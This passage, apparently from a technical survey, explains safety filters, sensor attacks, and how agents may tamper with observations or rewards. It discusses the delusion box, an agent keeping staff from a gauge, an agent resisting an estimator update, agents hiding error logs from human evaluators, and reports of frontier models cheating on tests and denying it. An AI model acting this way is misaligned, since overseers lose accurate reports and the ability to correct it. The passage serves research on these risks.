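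Designers do not always check for these gaps. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that the observation alone is enough to identify a failure. This assumption is reasonable for the paper's task of lifting an open bag without spilling its contents, but it would be false for the wax.

### Measuring what the observations reveal

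Kim and colleagues test for estimation gaps with mutual information, the average amount by which an observation X reduces uncertainty about a safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the entropy before the observation, and H(Y | X) is the average entropy after it. Dividing the difference between them by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes. For the tank, entropy falls from 0.47 bits to an average of 0.23, so the ordinary gauge removes about 51 percent of the uncertainty about pressure.

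Accuracy is a poor substitute for mutual information, because a program that output "no pressure" for every tank would be right 90 percent of the time and still have zero mutual information with the pressure. In the wax task, a simple classifier that used the colour images was 87 percent accurate, but those images removed only an estimated 22 percent of the uncertainty, compared with 80 percent for infrared images. These estimates are lower bounds, because a better classifier might extract more information.

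The measure does not detect prediction gaps. In the rice task, colour images removed 96 percent of the uncertainty about whether a spill had occurred, but they were little use for predicting one. Kim and colleagues therefore also ran each model forward for 16 steps and compared its predictions with what happened.

To address the estimation gap, the researchers trained a model to reconstruct both colour and infrared images from colour images alone. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with no infrared camera on the robot. Its mutual information with the safety label was no higher than before, so it had not learned to detect temperature. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but not when lifting was necessary, so it often acted earlier than needed.

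### Setting a threshold from past failures

For the prediction gap, they left the model as it was and changed the predicted probability at which the filter intervenes. They used conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives guarantees without assuming that a model's probabilities are right. To limit the share of dangerous actions that the filter accepts to δ, the designer:

1. collects n actions that led to failure and records the danger score that the model gave each one;
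2. sorts the scores and sets the threshold at the k-th smallest, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down;
3. has the filter refuse any new action that scores at or above the threshold.

The proof assumes that a new dangerous action is exchangeable with the old ones, so every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks, so it falls below the k-th smallest old score with probability at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ. With 50 spills and a limit δ of 12 percent, k is 6 and the bound is 6/51, or 11.8 percent.

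The bound holds however bad the score is, but a bad score makes the filter block more safe actions. With the threshold set this way, both rice filters allowed a spill in 14 percent of 50 trials with a full bottle, close to the target. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed pouring 60 percent of the time and the colour-only filter 18 percent.

This guarantee limits the probability that the filter accepts an action given that the action is dangerous, whereas a belief limit applies to the probability of danger given what the agent has observed. The tank's gauge reads "clear" for 5 percent of pressurised tanks, however common such tanks are. But the probability that a tank is pressurised after a "clear" reading is 0.6 percent if a tenth of all tanks are pressurised and 5.3 percent if half are. A designer who has only the conformal bound still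 needs to know how often danger arises.

The guarantee also applies only to the score that the designer calibrated. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues' *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user show the robot an image of an outcome to avoid. The team calibrates a threshold for how closely a situation resembles that image, then applies that threshold to a learned prediction of how close the robot will later come to the outcome. They acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover errors in that prediction.

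### When safe and unsafe states share a representation

The colour camera in the wax task could not measure temperature. A learned model can also discard information that its camera does capture. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct an extreme case. The true state has two coordinates, and the encoder, the part of the network that compresses observations, keeps only the first. In two possible runs, the first coordinate stays at zero. The second coordinate stays at zero in one run, which remains safe, and grows exponentially in the other, which becomes arbitrarily unsafe. The model predicts its own latent state perfectly in both runs, so an engineer would find no prediction error. A monitor that uses only the latent state and the controls cannot tell the runs apart.

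In milder cases a safety margin is enough. Let h measure true safety, with negative values for unsafe states. Among reachable states that share a latent state, the "fiber defect" is the largest amount by which h can fall below its value in a chosen reference state. If the defect is finite, the designer can tighten the filter by that amount plus an allowance for the model's prediction error, provided the robot can still meet the stricter condition. The defect is finite if, for example, the hidden quantity decays on its own or its effect on safety levels off.

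Calculating the fiber defect requires the true state. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) propose a measure, the overlap, that needs only a log of actions labelled safe or hazardous. They group log entries with similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous action.

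The overlap is the share of safe actions that fall in cells containing at least one hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no hazard in the log must refuse at least this share of the safe actions. Suppose cell j contains aⱼ safe actions and bⱼ hazards. The filter must refuse every cell where bⱼ is at least 1, including all aⱼ safe actions in it. Adding up the aⱼ for those cells and dividing by the total number of safe actions gives the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly those cells achieves the minimum.

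The gauge's two readings divide the tanks into two cells. Both cells contain pressurised tanks, so every harmless tank shares a cell with dangerous ones and the overlap is 100 percent. If the gauge never read "clear" on a pressurised tank, only the 90 harmless tanks with false alarms would share a cell with dangerous ones, and the overlap would be 10 percent.

The overlap depends on cell size, because very small cells would rarely contain two actions. It is therefore useful for comparing representations at the same resolution, but not as an absolute measure of caution.

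### What a conformal bound averages over

Mootz and colleagues compared three filters in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal. A block stands in a random place, and only the camera images show where it is. An action counts as a hazard if it leads to contact with a wall or the block, either straight away or while the ball brakes afterwards. The first filter used the planner's own latent state. The second used a version of it that the team had trained on the safety labels as well. The third had a separate encoder, trained on the safety labels alone. The team calibrated all three to accept at most 2 percent of hazards:

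| What the filter uses | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent state | 96–97 percent | 1.8 percent | 15.3 percent | 30.2 percent |
| Jointly trained latent state | 94–96 percent | 2.1 percent | 11.6 percent | 31.8 percent |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46 percent | 2.1 percent | 2.9 percent | 16.1 percent |

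The first filter met its bound even though it accepted more than one in seven of the hazards that the block caused. The bound applies to the average over all hazards, and most of them involved only the walls, which this filter handled well. In 600 pairs of scenes, only the position of the block differed, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter with the separate encoder accepted the safe action and refused the hazardous one in 86 percent of pairs, while the first filter did so in none.

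A designer who cares about one kind of hazard can calibrate on that kind alone. The designer must have anticipated the hazard and needs at least 49 examples of it for a 2 percent bound. A filter that cannot represent the block would then have to refuse even more actions that are safe to meet the bound.

The bound also averages over the calibration datasets the designer might collect. The average probability of accepting a new hazard is at most 2 percent, but the probability for a filter built from one particular dataset may be higher or lower.

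When the planner was running and the goal was reachable, it succeeded in 72 percent of episodes both with the filter that used the separate encoder and with no filter, compared with 39 percent with the filter that used the planner's own latent state. Collisions with the block fell from 11 to 1 percent of all episodes, and collisions with walls fell from 37 to 6 percent. The two more cautious filters had fewer wall collisions, largely because they stopped the ball so often.

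### When a planner chooses the actions

The calibration data for the maze came from random actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending the bound to a planner's proposed actions for future work. Those actions may not be exchangeable with random ones. A planner whose model omits the block can't plan around it. If every hazardous action it proposed involved the block but otherwise resembled those in the log, the first filter would accept about 15 percent of them instead of 2 percent.

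A related bias arises when a designer estimates the risk of many whole policies from the same data and deploys the most ambitious one that appears to meet the limit. This favours policies whose estimated risk happens to be too low, as Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues explain in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026). Their method starts from a policy already known to be safe and caps how many times more likely the new policy may be to take any action than the safe one. The designer knows how often each policy would choose each action, and so can reweight the safe policy's data to estimate the risk at each cap. The search begins with the most cautious cap and stops before the estimated risk, with an allowance for error, exceeds the limit.

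That reweighting assumes that the surroundings respond to a given action as they did before, but people may not. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that keeps a distance from a pedestrian calculated from past data. If the pedestrian usually stays close to the predicted path, the car can leave less room and drive faster. But pedestrians behave differently in front of a faster car, so the old data no longer apply. New data would change the distance, which would change the driving again.

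One remedy is to calculate the furthest that a change in the car's plan could shift the pedestrian's path, and add it to the distance measured under the old plan. The car can then adopt the new plan, collect data and repeat the process. This requires a known limit on how strongly pedestrians react to the car, and a first plan that is already safe. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) instead calculates a separate error bound for each small region of situations, assuming that errors change little within a region. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) seeks a guarantee that holds once the predictor and the behaviour it provokes no longer change in response to each other.

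Learned safety filters are subject to the same mismatch, without any conformal bound. Nakamura and colleagues found that a filter trained only on the cautious actions of its own fallback policy misjudged the actions a robot needs for its task. Adding data from the task policy and making the filter's safety scores vary more smoothly together raised the robot's rate of safely lifting the bag from 38 to 80 percent of trials.

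### Attacks on sensors

An attacker can do more damage than a random fault because the attacker chooses when the sensor is wrong. Suppose someone makes the tank's gauge read "clear" for every pressurised tank and leaves its other readings alone. The robot still calculates a 0.6 percent probability of pressure after each "clear" reading, but the true figure is 100 out of 910, or 11 percent. Attacks of this sort are practical. Researchers have altered a self-driving car's distance measurements with a laser, and forced a yacht's autopilot off course with false satellite signals. (An agent that interferes with its own sensors raises different questions, because its objective may be what rewards the interference.)

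*Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xiang, Fulton and Chong, 2021) models attacks in the differential dynamic logic that Martins and colleagues used for their plane. Each measured quantity has one variable for its true value and another for its sensed value, such as v_p and v_s for speed. When the sensor is uncompromised, the controller begins each round by setting v_s equal to v_p. To model an attack, the engineer deletes that step and lets v_s take any value. The controller still acts on v_s, but the physics and the safety requirement depend on v_p.

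A system is called robustly safe if its safety with uncompromised sensors implies its safety under attack. To prove this, it is enough to show that every run under attack has a matching run with uncompromised sensors in which the variables that safety depends on have the same values. This does not require proving that the original system is safe, which may be infeasible. The property is called relational because it compares two sets of runs.

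A car that must stop before an obstacle is not robustly safe if an attacker controls its only speed sensor. The attacker can report a low speed and make the car accelerate when it no longer has room to brake. If the car uses a majority vote of three sensors, it is robustly safe against an attacker who controls any one of them, because the other two still report the true speed and form the majority.

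An attacker who wants to avoid detection may have to keep the false readings close to the truth. Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks*, measure how much such a limited attack reduces a system's safety margin. In their example, the temperature in a cooling system starts at 100 degrees and must stay at or below 105. Without an attack, it never exceeds 101, which leaves a margin of 4 degrees. If an attacker can shift the readings by up to 0.3 degrees, cooling may start later and the temperature can reach 101.3. The margin then falls to 3.7 degrees, or 92.5 percent of the original.

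A controller designed with no margin can fail under even a tiny attack. Xiang and colleagues also describe a car that adds 2 metres per second to its measured speed before deciding whether it may accelerate. If the car starts with enough room, it stays safe and keeps at least a quarter of its original margin when an attacker shifts the speed reading by up to 1 metre per second.

### Choosing a remedy

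Planning for the worst possible error, as that car does, protects against both faults and attacks if the error has a limit. The error of a gauge that can be stuck on "clear" has no useful limit, so planning for the worst at the tank means leaving every valve shut.

If errors are random but their rates are uncertain, the designer can require the robot to meet its belief limit under every model in a set. If between 0 and 2 percent of gauges are stuck, the probability of pressure after one "clear" reading is between 0.6 and 0.84 percent. A robot with a belief limit of 1 percent may therefore open the valve without knowing the exact share, and would stay within the limit with up to 3.4 percent of gauges stuck. With a limit of 0.05 percent, two "clear" readings are enough if no gauges are stuck, but no number of consecutive "clear" readings is enough if 2 percent are. This method does not protect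 against a fault that is missing from every model in the set.

Adding sensors can reduce the risk that remains however many times a single sensor is read. If 1 percent of gauges are stuck, independently of one another, the probability of pressure is 0.048 percent after one "clear" reading from each of two gauges, compared with 0.17 percent after two "clear" readings from the same gauge.

How the robot combines the readings matters as well. The proof about the car's three speed sensors assumes that the honest ones are exact, and the tank's gauges are not. The next table gives the expected numbers for 1,000 tanks, first with no attack and then with one gauge that an attacker has fixed on "clear":

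| Rule for opening | Pressurised tanks opened | Harmless tanks opened | Pressurised tanks opened under attack | Harmless tanks opened under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gauge reads "clear" | 6 | 811 | 100 | 900 |
| At least two of three read "clear" | 1 | 875 | 11.5 | 891 |
| All three read "clear" | 0.02 | 658 | 0.35 | 731 |

A majority vote opens the largest number of harmless tanks when nobody interferes. But if an attacker controls one gauge, an error in just one of the other two can open a dangerous tank. Requiring all three gauges to read "clear" is much safer, but it lets an attacker keep every valve shut by fixing a single gauge on "alarm".

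All these figures depend on the gauges failing independently. If one tank in 1,000 has a blocked pipe that makes all three gauges read "clear", the number of pressurised tanks opened under the strictest rule rises from 0.02 to 0.12. A fourth gauge on the same pipe would barely reduce that number, but one mounted elsewhere on the tank would help more.

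## Objectives defined over observations and the incentive to tamper with sensors

An observation requirement refers only to what the sensors report, not to the true state. For the tank, it could be "never open the valve while the gauge shows an alarm". An inspector can check this from the robot's log by comparing each opening with the reading before it. The inspector doesn't need the gauge's error rates, which checking a belief limit would require. A program can make the same check while the robot is running and prevent the valve from opening when that would violate the requirement.

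In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) says that an agent's score should ideally depend on the actual state of its environment. Because this is impossible, he says, designers commonly calculate the score from what the agent observes.

With a working gauge, the requirement is effective. The robot opens 815 of every 1,000 tanks, and only five of those are under pressure. But a robot that can interfere with the gauge could also comply by tampering with it.

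### The tampering argument

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analyse sensor tampering with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which lets an agent alter its observations before receiving them. The environment produces an observation e, and the agent receives d(e), where d is a function the agent chooses. Initially, d leaves observations unchanged. A reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximise a numerical reward that arrives as part of its observations, so it will choose a d that always outputs the highest possible reward.

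The agent doesn't have to be certain that it has such a box. Let p be the probability that it does, let 1 be the highest reward, and let r be the average reward the agent would get by leaving the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent would get the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

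p > 1 / (2 − r).

A robot that earns 0.815 points per tank with its ordinary gauge would use a delusion box once it was more than 84 percent sure it had one.

Applied to a real sensor, the argument has five premises:

1. The objective or requirement depends only on observations.
2. The agent has an action that changes how the observations depend on the true state.
3. With that action, the agent can score higher than it could by doing the task as intended.
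4. The agent can predict this, and it chooses actions by their predicted score.
5. The agent doesn't lose more from the change than it gains.

If all five premises are true, the agent will tamper with the sensor. A designer can try to make the second premise false by putting the gauge in a locked case, but Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, expect that a sufficiently capable agent could get around most such defences. The fourth premise is not true of every agent trained on a reward. Training may give an agent habits that earned reward in the past, without making it look for new ways to get more. A robot trained this way might never discover that covering the gauge would earn it more reward.

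The main objection is to the fifth premise. An agent that corrupts its sensors loses information it may need to plan. Suppose that covering the gauge makes it always read "clear", and that each accident puts the robot out of action for a while. Per 1,000 tanks, covering the gauge adds 185 openings and 95 accidents. This benefits the robot only if each accident makes it miss fewer than about 1.9 openings.

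This protection is weak because it depends on the robot needing that particular sensor. Everitt and colleagues point out that the deterrent disappears if the agent and its reward function use different observations. A robot with a second gauge could cover the official one and still get the readings it needs. Similarly, Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent can replace the reward and leave the rest of its observations intact.

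Two of the other agents give up more when they use the box, because they stop observing the world. One seeks a goal defined over observations, and uses the box to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. Another earns reward for predicting its observations, and uses the box to make them predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge will not keep using the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has made up.

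Ring and Orseau also consider what happens if the environment can rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, they argue that the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. The delusion box already guarantees its reward, so the only remaining threat is a change to the agent's program, which operates the box. By the same reasoning, a robot that gets more reward when a gauge is covered has an incentive to keep maintenance staff away from the gauge.

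### Three robots with a gauge cover

Suppose that a robot earns one point for each valve it opens and can fit a cover that makes the gauge read "clear" for every tank. What it does with the cover depends on the rule it has to follow. For 1,000 tanks, the expected numbers under three rules are:

| Rule | Valves opened with the gauge uncovered | Valves opened with the gauge covered | Pressurised tanks opened with the gauge covered |
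|---|---|---|---|
| Never open on an alarm | 815 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Belief limit of 1 percent, with an estimator that ignores the cover | 815 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Belief limit of 1 percent, with an estimator that models the cover | 815 | 0 | 0 |

The robot with the observation requirement covers the gauge and opens every valve. The covered gauge gives no alarms, so the robot never opens a valve during one, but it opens a pressurised tank in 10 percent of runs.

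A belief limit doesn't help if the estimator (the part of the program that calculates the belief) assumes that the gauge is always uncovered. When the gauge is covered, the estimator still calculates a 0.6 percent probability of pressure after each "clear" reading, but the true figure is 10 percent. This could happen if engineers wrote the estimator in advance and the robot later learned by trial and error that covering the gauge leads to more openings. An inspector who recalculates the beliefs with the same estimator will find no violation, but could still notice too many "clear" readings, since a working gauge would give 20 in a row only 1.7 percent of the time.

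The robot whose estimator models the cover knows that a covered gauge reads "clear" whether or not there is pressure. The two likelihoods in Bayes' rule are then equal, so the belief stays at 10 percent after the reading. The 1 percent limit therefore forbids opening, which gives the robot a reason not to cover the gauge. The robot doesn't have to be sure that the cover is on. As with stuck gauges, a probability above about 3.4 percent that the gauge is covered is enough to forbid opening after a single "clear" reading.

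If the limit were 10 percent, this robot could cover the gauge, learn nothing and open every valve, so it would gain by staying ignorant, as described earlier. Modelling the cover also protects only against tampering that the robot knows about. If someone else secretly covers the gauge, the robot is misled as badly as by any other attack on its sensors.

### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

Everitt and colleagues study these incentives with causal influence diagrams, which have a node for each decision the agent makes, each reward it receives and each other relevant variable. Arrows represent causal influence, except that an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. An agent has an "instrumental goal" to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. This requires a path of arrows in the diagram from a decision, through the event, to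 a reward.

The method can rule incentives out but cannot prove that they exist, because an arrow shows only that one variable may affect another. For problems with a single decision, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues prove an exact version in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019). This version first removes the arrows for information that is of no use to the decision. The agent would then gain by controlling a variable, under some choice of probabilities, if and only if a path still leads from that variable to a reward.

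The kind of path also matters. In an example from that paper, a program uses the step count from a fitness tracker to recommend how many calories a person should eat. Its objective is the person's fitness. The step count affects fitness only through the program's recommendation, so the program could benefit from a more accurate count but not from an inflated one. If its designers had used the step count as the objective, the count would have a direct path to the reward, and the program could benefit from inflating the count.

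For tampering, Everitt and colleagues add a variable for the relationship between the true state and the observation. The incentive appears as the path

action → relationship between state and observation → observation → reward.

Tampering with the input to a reward function can be defined as changing the relationship between that input and the state of the world beyond its intended range. Some changes are acceptable, such as those caused by a robot turning its head. The relationship has to concern the features of the world that matter for the task. A camera with a photograph taped in front of it still correctly shows what is in front of it, but it no longer shows the designer what is in the room.

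The main example is a grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds. The designer wants the diamonds in a goal area, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear there in the agent's latest observation. The agent sees only four squares at a time. By visiting a special square, it can add a fake diamond to its view. The fake stays in view wherever the agent goes, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. There is only one real diamond, so the agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and walking to the goal area. If it tries to add a fifth fake, all the fakes disappear and its view is clear again.

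Everitt and colleagues distinguish sensor tampering from two related problems. In the first, an agent tampers with the reward function itself, for example by editing the program that calculates the reward. In the second, it exploits a badly chosen reward function without changing the function or its inputs. For example, a robot rewarded for every valve it opens might open and close the same one all day, even though every reading in its log is accurate.

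### Rewarding the whole history

One remedy is to base the reward on the complete record of observations and actions, instead of the latest observation. Everitt and colleagues note that Daniel Dewey called maximising such a reward "observation-utility maximisation". The agent can still influence the inputs to this reward, but they include its own actions, so designers can withhold reward from a robot whose log contains the action "cover the gauge".

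They claim that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, there is a history-based reward function that avoids input tampering. The history records what the agent observed and did, so the designer can give reward only as long as every action matches that policy. In the grid, the agent would earn reward only for taking one step up, moving right and then stopping.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who already knew the right policy would normally just program it. A useful reward function has to reward success however the agent achieves it, so the designer has to anticipate how the agent could fake success. At the tank, a rule against the action "cover the gauge" doesn't prohibit disconnecting its wire or parking a cart in front of it.

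The claim's condition is also hard to meet. With the ordinary gauge, no policy reliably opens the harmless tanks while leaving the pressurised ones shut, so no history-based reward can produce that result. Such a reward can at most stop the robot from making its information worse. It also cannot prevent an agent from replacing the reward function, because the original function has no effect once it is replaced.

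### Rewarding the belief

Hibbard's proposal is to calculate the score from the agent's model of the world. Let h be the history so far, z a possible hidden state and u(h, z) the score the agent deserves if z is the true state. The agent's score is then

Σ_z P(z | h) u(h, z),

where P(z | h) is its belief in z. Observations affect the score by informing this belief, so the agent gains nothing from an observation that merely looks good.

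Hibbard gives two worked examples in which the agent can overwrite its own observations. In the simpler one, the agent scores a point when its last action matches the position of a switch, on or off, which it can observe directly unless it overwrites the observation. The switch keeps its position for four steps and is then set at random. An agent that watches the switch can predict its position in three steps out of four and has to guess in the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875 points per step. If it permanently overwrites its observations, it has to guess every time and averages only 0.5, so it chooses not to overwrite them.

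In the other example, the agent must match a variable it never observes directly but can infer from two others. At each step there is a 1 percent chance that the usual pattern breaks, so an agent that stopped observing would gradually lose track of the variable. Hibbard notes that this reason to keep observing disappears if the environment is deterministic. Once the agent has learned an accurate model, it can predict everything without observing, so it doesn't need working sensors to score well.

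In both examples, the agent must know the state to act well. Everitt and colleagues observe that Hibbard demonstrates the method only in specific cases. The form of the score also matters. Hibbard's score, like the penalty of 10 points per accident at the tank, is an average over possible states, so extra information can't lower its expected value if the agent uses the information well. A belief limit jumps at a threshold, so it can still reward a robot for avoiding information.

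The method also needs a good model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this, but argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will have much simpler problems than self-deception, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting itself. But a model with one gap is more dangerous than this argument implies. The robot whose estimator ignores the cover is right about everything else, and it would pass any test in which the gauge was uncovered.

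### Changes to the agent's own model

Everitt and colleagues identify a further complication that arises when an agent's model changes. A reward function that takes beliefs as input must match the way the model represents them. Suppose a model represents 90 percent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and after further training represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function stays the same, it will now encourage the opposite behaviour.

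How an agent responds to changes in its model depends on whether it takes them into account when it plans. For example, the robot with a belief limit of 0.05 percent opens a valve after two "clear" readings because its model leaves out stuck gauges. Engineers want to install a better estimator that allows for stuck gauges, under which two "clear" readings are not enough. If the robot takes changes to its model into account, it can foresee that the update will stop it from opening many valves that are safe according to its present model, so it has a reason to avoid the update.

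A robot that ignores such changes plans as if it will always have its present estimator, so it has no reason to resist or seek the update. After the update, it plans with the new estimator.

Everitt and colleagues claim that an agent that plans around changes to its predictive model may have an instrumental goal to preserve that model. It could also protect its objective by making sure that the reward function changes to match the model. They claim that an agent that ignores such changes has no instrumental goal to influence its model. Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the model is "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the model and reacted to what they found, the agent might have a reason to change it for their benefit. The claim about agents that ignore changes also assumes that the agent doesn't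 treat future versions of its model as evidence about the world.

Both designs evaluate the future with the present model. This is essential because a robot that scored its plans by what its estimator would report at the time could replace the estimator with one that always reported 0.6 percent, creating a delusion box inside its own program.

Even an agent with no reason to change its model can fail in two other ways. The reward function may misread its beliefs, in which case the agent can earn reward by getting into states of belief that the function misinterprets. Or the beliefs may not include the relevant fact. A model trained to predict observations has no reason to represent something that no possible observation would ever reveal. In the grid, the agent can remove the fake diamonds and see the real ones again, so a good predictive model has a reason to keep track of them. (How a designer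 finds the right variable inside a learned model is a separate problem.)

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A reward can also depend on what a person observes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of attempts at a task, a program infers a score from their preferences, and training adjusts the AI system to maximise that score. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people see only part of each attempt.

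In one example, an agent installs two pieces of software on a user's computer, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second piece of software, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error. An evaluator who thinks a hidden failure is unlikely will prefer this log to one that shows an error, so training on the evaluator's preferences teaches the agent to hide its errors.

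An evaluator can also be too suspicious. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so the evaluator suspects the agent did nothing. The agent learns to produce a long, detailed log to prove it did the work, although the evaluator would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues call hiding errors "deceptive inflation" and the excessive log "overjustification".

They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever feedback of this kind leads training to the wrong policy. Let J be a policy's true average score and J_obs the average score it appears to have from what the evaluators see. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which they overestimate its attempts, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

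J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

If the policy that maximizes J_obs does not maximize J, and vice versa, then the policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ is larger. Either the evaluators overestimate it more, which is deceptive inflation, or they underestimate it less at the expense of the true score, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes that the evaluator always sees the same thing in the same state.

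The tank example shows how far the supervisor's estimate can be from the true score. Suppose the supervisor gives one point for each opened valve and subtracts 10 if that tank was pressurised, but sees only the gauge readings and which valves the robot opens. If the robot leaves the gauge uncovered, the supervisor estimates 765 points per 1,000 tanks, which is correct on average. If the robot covers the gauge, the supervisor estimates 939 points, but the true score is zero.

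The supervisor makes this mistake because they don't know what the robot does with the cover. Lang and colleagues note that if an evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J. They call this case unrealistic because the evaluator would have to work out the policy's value without relying on anything the agent showed.

A more practical approach is for the training program to account for what the evaluator can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simple simulations where ordinary training chose the wrong policy, and it found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so feedback reveals only the average value of the two cases. The program can therefore assign a very high value to success with errors hidden, and more feedback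 of the same kind would not correct this. Evaluators would need different observations, such as full inspections of some attempts.

### When interference helps

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is too strict to require that an agent never reduce what people can observe. The assistant in the paper has exactly the same objective as the person it helps. An action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and on the reward but would give the person more information about the state. One signal gives more information than another if someone who has the first could recreate the second by adding noise.

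In the paper's example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of a program and will install one of them. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the person's other software, but it can affect what the person sees only by removing items from the list. It removes the incompatible versions, and the person chooses one that works. Every optimal strategy for the pair requires these removals, even though each one hides a true fact about what is available.

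Whether this counts as a loss of information depends on what the person knows about the assistant. A person who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions can learn from the shortened list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore define interference for whole policies as well as for single actions. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere. If the assistant can send the person unlimited messages without penalty, it doesn't need to take any single action that interferes, either.

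They also find two reasons for interference that remain when the person doesn't respond perfectly. One is to learn what the person wants. For example, an assistant may describe two similar computers as very different because the person's choice between them will be useful later. This incentive disappears if the person can tell the assistant their preferences.

The other reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose one of two commands is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual shows which command is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that users are more likely to choose wrongly when the difference in value seems small. In a standard model of such errors, users who read the summary expect a difference of 4 and get about 3.93 on average. Users who read the manual get about 3.86,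 because they choose wrongly more often when they know the difference is only 1.

These results depend on the assistant sharing the person's objective. The tank robot doesn't share the operator's, since it earns points for opening valves. But the results do mean that a designer can't identify harmful interference just by looking for actions that hide something. If a person knows the assistant's policy, their beliefs can stay calibrated even when it interferes, just as the robot that models the cover is uncertain but not misled. For a safety gauge, it is sensible to forbid the robot to touch the gauge and give it a separate way to report what it knows.

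### How often current AI agents cheat

Current AI agents often satisfy a check without doing the task behind it, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios, and gives 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rates range from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

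Models have also cheated at high rates in cybersecurity tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which all five models cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models on 23 tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5 percent, but the models solved only 26.1 percent of tasks without cheating. Telling them not to cheat, with a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning that cheating meant failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent.

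Most of the behaviour described in these reports is not strictly sensor tampering. According to Faisal, Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes interfering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. A measurement of the free space would still have been accurate. The published cheating rates are therefore an upper limit on how often the testers caught agents tampering, and the actual figure could be much lower.

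In Kouremetis's tests, agents searched the internet for published solutions and read files that contained the secret text they were supposed to find by breaking into a system. The check correctly confirmed that they had the text, but having it no longer showed that they could break in. Making the check tamper-proof would not have helped. The designers would have had to keep the answers out of reach or examine how each agent got its answer, as Kouremetis did for all 1,518 runs.

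## Naming a hidden variable inside a learned model

A belief limit on "the tank is under pressure" assumes that the robot's model has a variable with that meaning, and that the designer knows which one it is. Both assumptions hold if an engineer wrote the model by hand. But if the robot learned its model by predicting gauge readings and camera images, the model may consist of millions of numbers without labels. Some function of those numbers may track the pressure closely, and the designer has to find it before attaching a limit to it. (A learned model can also lack the variable altogether, like the models trained on colour images of the wax.)

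### Goals about the environment

*Environmental goals*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes the problem using the example of an agent that is supposed to put an apricot on a plate. A person watches the plate and presses a reward button when they see an apricot, so the agent has the usual incentive to tamper, for example by using fake apricots that are easy to make.

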